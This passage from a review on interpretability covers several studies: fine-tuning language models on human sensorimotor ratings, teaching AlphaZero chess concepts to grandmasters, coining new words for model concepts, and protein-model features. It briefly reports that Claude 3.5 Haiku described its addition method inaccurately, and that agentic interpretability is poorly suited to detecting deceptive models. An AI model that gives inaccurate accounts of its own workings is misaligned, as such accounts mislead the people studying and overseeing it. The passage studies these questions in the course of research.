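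Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, addressed the gap that Xu's team had found in ratings of the senses and movement. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, on people's ratings of English words. The rank correlation between word distances calculated from the model's ratings and those calculated from people's ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on the English words. Its ratings of movement also improved, from a correlation of 0.11 to 0.35, although it was trained only on ratings of the senses.

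The model improved less on taste, probably because most words have almost no taste, so the ratings hardly vary. The gains also depended heavily on the training format. When the team presented the sensory ratings as questions and answers, the model hardly improved at giving ratings, and on 5 of the 11 scales it was no better than before. So the model may have learned how people fill in a rating scale more than what it is like to smell or lift something. The study compares only the model's answers, not its activations, and Du's team had found that the two can differ a good deal.

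Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025, is the largest attempt to make a language model behave like people. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) reports that Centaur predicted people's choices better than every specialised model it was compared with, but objects that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also doubts that reproducing human behaviour indicates shared mechanisms, and recommends examining the training data closely.

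This objection is sound if Centaur is supposed to be a theory of the mind, for the same reasons that applied to GPT-4 and theory of mind. But it can still be a useful benchmark. If a simple psychological theory predicts people's choices much worse than Centaur does, those choices contain a pattern that the theory misses. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained 14 smaller models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. The larger models did not fit these experiments better, but they did better on other experiments.

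### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero's activations and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

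Before AlphaZero moves, it searches through possible continuations and ends up with a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The team looked for a sparse vector $v$, with few nonzero entries, that meets the condition

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ contains the network's activations on the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ those on a rejected one. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 0, 2) on the preferred line, and (1, 1, 2) and then (2, 3, 2) on the rejected one. Only the first number is higher on the preferred line at both steps, so $v = (1, 0, 0)$ would do.

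Most of the vectors were useless or familiar, so the team filtered them in two ways:

- To check that a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions with the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- To check that a concept was new, they tested whether they could rebuild its vector better from AlphaZero's own games than from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

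The check for novelty covers only what happens in grandmasters' games. A grandmaster may well know an idea that rarely comes up.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to these puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
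|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. This goes against a basic principle of chess, but it works here because the black king is weakened. Without the pawn move, White would lose. The grandmaster missed this idea, but after studying other examples of the concept, scored 2 of 4 on it, up from 0 of 4.

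Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but the reported counts imply one of at least 0.3. The evidence is therefore weaker than reported, though the gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general, and they call the study a proof of concept.

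Some knowledge from machines also seems to last once people have learned it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) had people learn a task from the generation before them. Populations whose earliest teachers included machines earned more in every later generation, including the fourth, than populations with only human teachers.

### New words for model concepts

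The chess players learned from examples, and the team found it hard to put the concepts into words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for such concepts. A network may have a neuron that roughly tracks whether a text is positive, but calling it a "sentiment" neuron suggests that it tracks exactly what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind researchers that the network's concept may differ from the human one. They could also use the word in sentences instead of describing the concept each time, as people do with "house".

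A model won't understand a new word without help. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study in which replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation quality. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) solve this by training the new word's embedding and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They added a word to Gemma 3 4B and trained its embedding on 2,100 examples, which paired requests containing the word, such as "Give me a … answer", with answers that had the intended property.

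They did this for seven properties, including brevity, flattery and deliberate wrongness. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. They then asked the model what each word meant, replaced the word in the request with the model's description, and measured the effect again. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, although the model had never seen a definition. But the word that made the model overuse "like" closed the whole gap, while the model's description of it closed only 32%.

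Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to produce single-sentence answers, and the model gave "lack" as a synonym. When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It shows that a description can control a model without telling a person anything, so passing their test doesn't show that people understand the description.

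All seven properties were already human concepts. The position paper also describes training a word for what a model itself rates as a good answer, which is closer to the aim of learning from the model. But the word only gives people a way to refer to the concept. They still have to work out what it means from the answers the model gives when prompted with it.

### Models that explain themselves

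Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue for an approach in which the model talks with the user and keeps track of what the user already knows, to help the user build an accurate picture of the model. They imagine a chess program that notices that a player understands sacrifices but has trouble with slow positional play, and then invents puzzles just beyond the player's level. Researchers could also question a model while they change its activations, somewhat as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery.

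A model may describe itself wrongly. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, although their attribution graph showed that it had used a different method. Its training data included many explanations of addition, but the model had not been trained to report its own steps, so the wrong answer need not have been deception.

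Kim and colleagues accept that their approach is poorly suited to finding deception and will miss things, but they argue that people should use it while models are still mostly cooperative. They also admit that it will be hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method. Two users will have different conversations, so nobody can repeat an experiment exactly.

How serious the objection is depends on what the user wants to know. If the model explains a chess idea, a player can test the idea on the board, so it doesn't matter whether AlphaZero's activations work that way. The same goes for a conjecture about knots. If the user wants to know how the model itself works, its account is only a hypothesis, which researchers have to test with interventions like the ones on Haiku.

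### Features in protein and genome models

Biologists can use this, because some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids (or residues), the building blocks of a protein. Genome models do something similar with DNA. Evo 2, for example, has 40 billion parameters and learned from more than 128,000 genomes, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*.

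Some of what protein language models represent matches known biology. The review *From conservation scores to language models* describes attention heads that connect residues far apart in the sequence but close together in the folded protein. In one analysis, up to 63% of the strongest attention weights connected residues close in space, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review warns that this is only a correlation, so the model may not use the information in its predictions.

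Other researchers train sparse autoencoders on these models and look up the features in a database. *RumiFold* (2026) compared features from a protein model with 562 annotations for single residues, such as binding sites, and 8,714 for whole proteins, all from the curated database Swiss-Prot. With so many annotations, some features will match one by chance. But 13.7% of the trained features matched, compared with only 1.1% of those in an untrained dictionary, so most of the matches are probably real. Most of the matching features detect a family of related proteins.

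The 86.3% of features without a match could represent new biology, known biology that the database lacks, or nothing of interest. Databases do have large gaps. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that in 2025 the main database of short functional patterns in proteins contained only about 350 of them, because finding one in the laboratory is slow. An AI system can describe the remaining features quickly. For example, GPT-5 described all 16,384 features in the dictionary used in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), including 1,189 for chemical reactions and 2,984 for binding sites. But those descriptions are guesses from another model, and the results with random networks showed that a plausible description can mean very little.

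Two studies went a step further by testing a feature on new data or proposing new biology:

- One Evo 2 feature responds to prophages, stretches of virus DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* tested it on other genomes. In some it picked out the prophages cleanly, while in others it was noisy or responded to unrelated DNA. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its average score was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations.
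- *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features linked to how much heat nanobodies (small antibody fragments) can withstand. Some pointed to residues that biologists already knew to be stabilising. Others pointed to residues that nobody had linked to stability before.

The nanobody study rightly describes the new residues as candidates. To test one, biologists would have to change it, make the altered nanobody and measure the temperature at which it unfolds. A match with a database can't replace this experiment, because a database can confirm only what biologists already know. The evidence that these features reflect known biology is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they have revealed anything new.

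### Why biological features are easier to check

Researchers can check their labels for a protein model's features against the annotations in Swiss-Prot, which biologists wrote without reference to the model. Someone who labels a language model's feature "hostility to immigrants" has no such record and usually relies on people, or another language model, reading the texts that activate it. A protein feature also points to particular residues, so it leads directly to an experiment. Because the claim that a residue stabilises a protein is about the protein, biologists can accept it if the experiment confirms it, even if they have misunderstood the model.

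Researchers who study general language models can still adopt several of these practices. They can compare their features with those of an untrained dictionary, test a feature on data from a different source, as the study of prophages did, and check whether a simple classifier does better. They can also look for subjects with independent records. For example, a feature for Supreme Court cases or chemical compounds is easy to check against a list, but no such list exists for sarcasm or suspicion.

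### Concepts without a human equivalent

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. The argument that some model concepts have no human equivalent goes roughly as follows:

1. A concept is a way of grouping cases that helps with some task.
2. Models learn from different data than people do, with different objectives and limits, so different groupings will help them.
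3. In some tasks models do better than any person, so some of their groupings must capture things that people have missed.
4. Therefore, some of their concepts have no human equivalent.

The second premise holds less often than one might expect. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the model's activations. The rules of chess apparently favour some concepts whether the player is a human or a machine. The third premise leaves out other reasons a model might do better. AlphaZero evaluates far more positions than a grandmaster, and many of the ideas Schut's team found combine known principles in unusual ways.

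The conclusion is also ambiguous. It may mean that people have no word for the concept now, or that they could never learn it. The first is very likely true, since the grandmasters had no name for what they learned, and "lack" means something to two models that it doesn't mean to people. Schut's results can't settle whether the second is true, because the team kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn quickly. This filter may have removed any concepts that people can't grasp.

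Some researchers expect the question to disappear as models improve and become more like people. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between models and people will probably widen once models do things that nobody knows how to do. Others think existing words are enough, because a long description can express any concept. Hewitt's team concedes that this may be possible, but says people can't think or talk efficiently with a paragraph in place of a word. The reply is fair, but on that view the lack of an equivalent word is an inconvenience and doesn't limit what people can understand.

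The hardest part is telling a concept that people don't have from no concept at all, because both look like a meaningless mixture. Cammarata's neuron for "pr" and the network that multiplies modulo 113 were both puzzling until researchers found the right way to look at them, and both concepts turned out to be human. So failing to interpret a feature is weak evidence that people can't understand it. It is better evidence of a real concept if people who have studied examples of it can pick out new ones, even if they can't name it, as the grandmasters did for at least some of the chess concepts.
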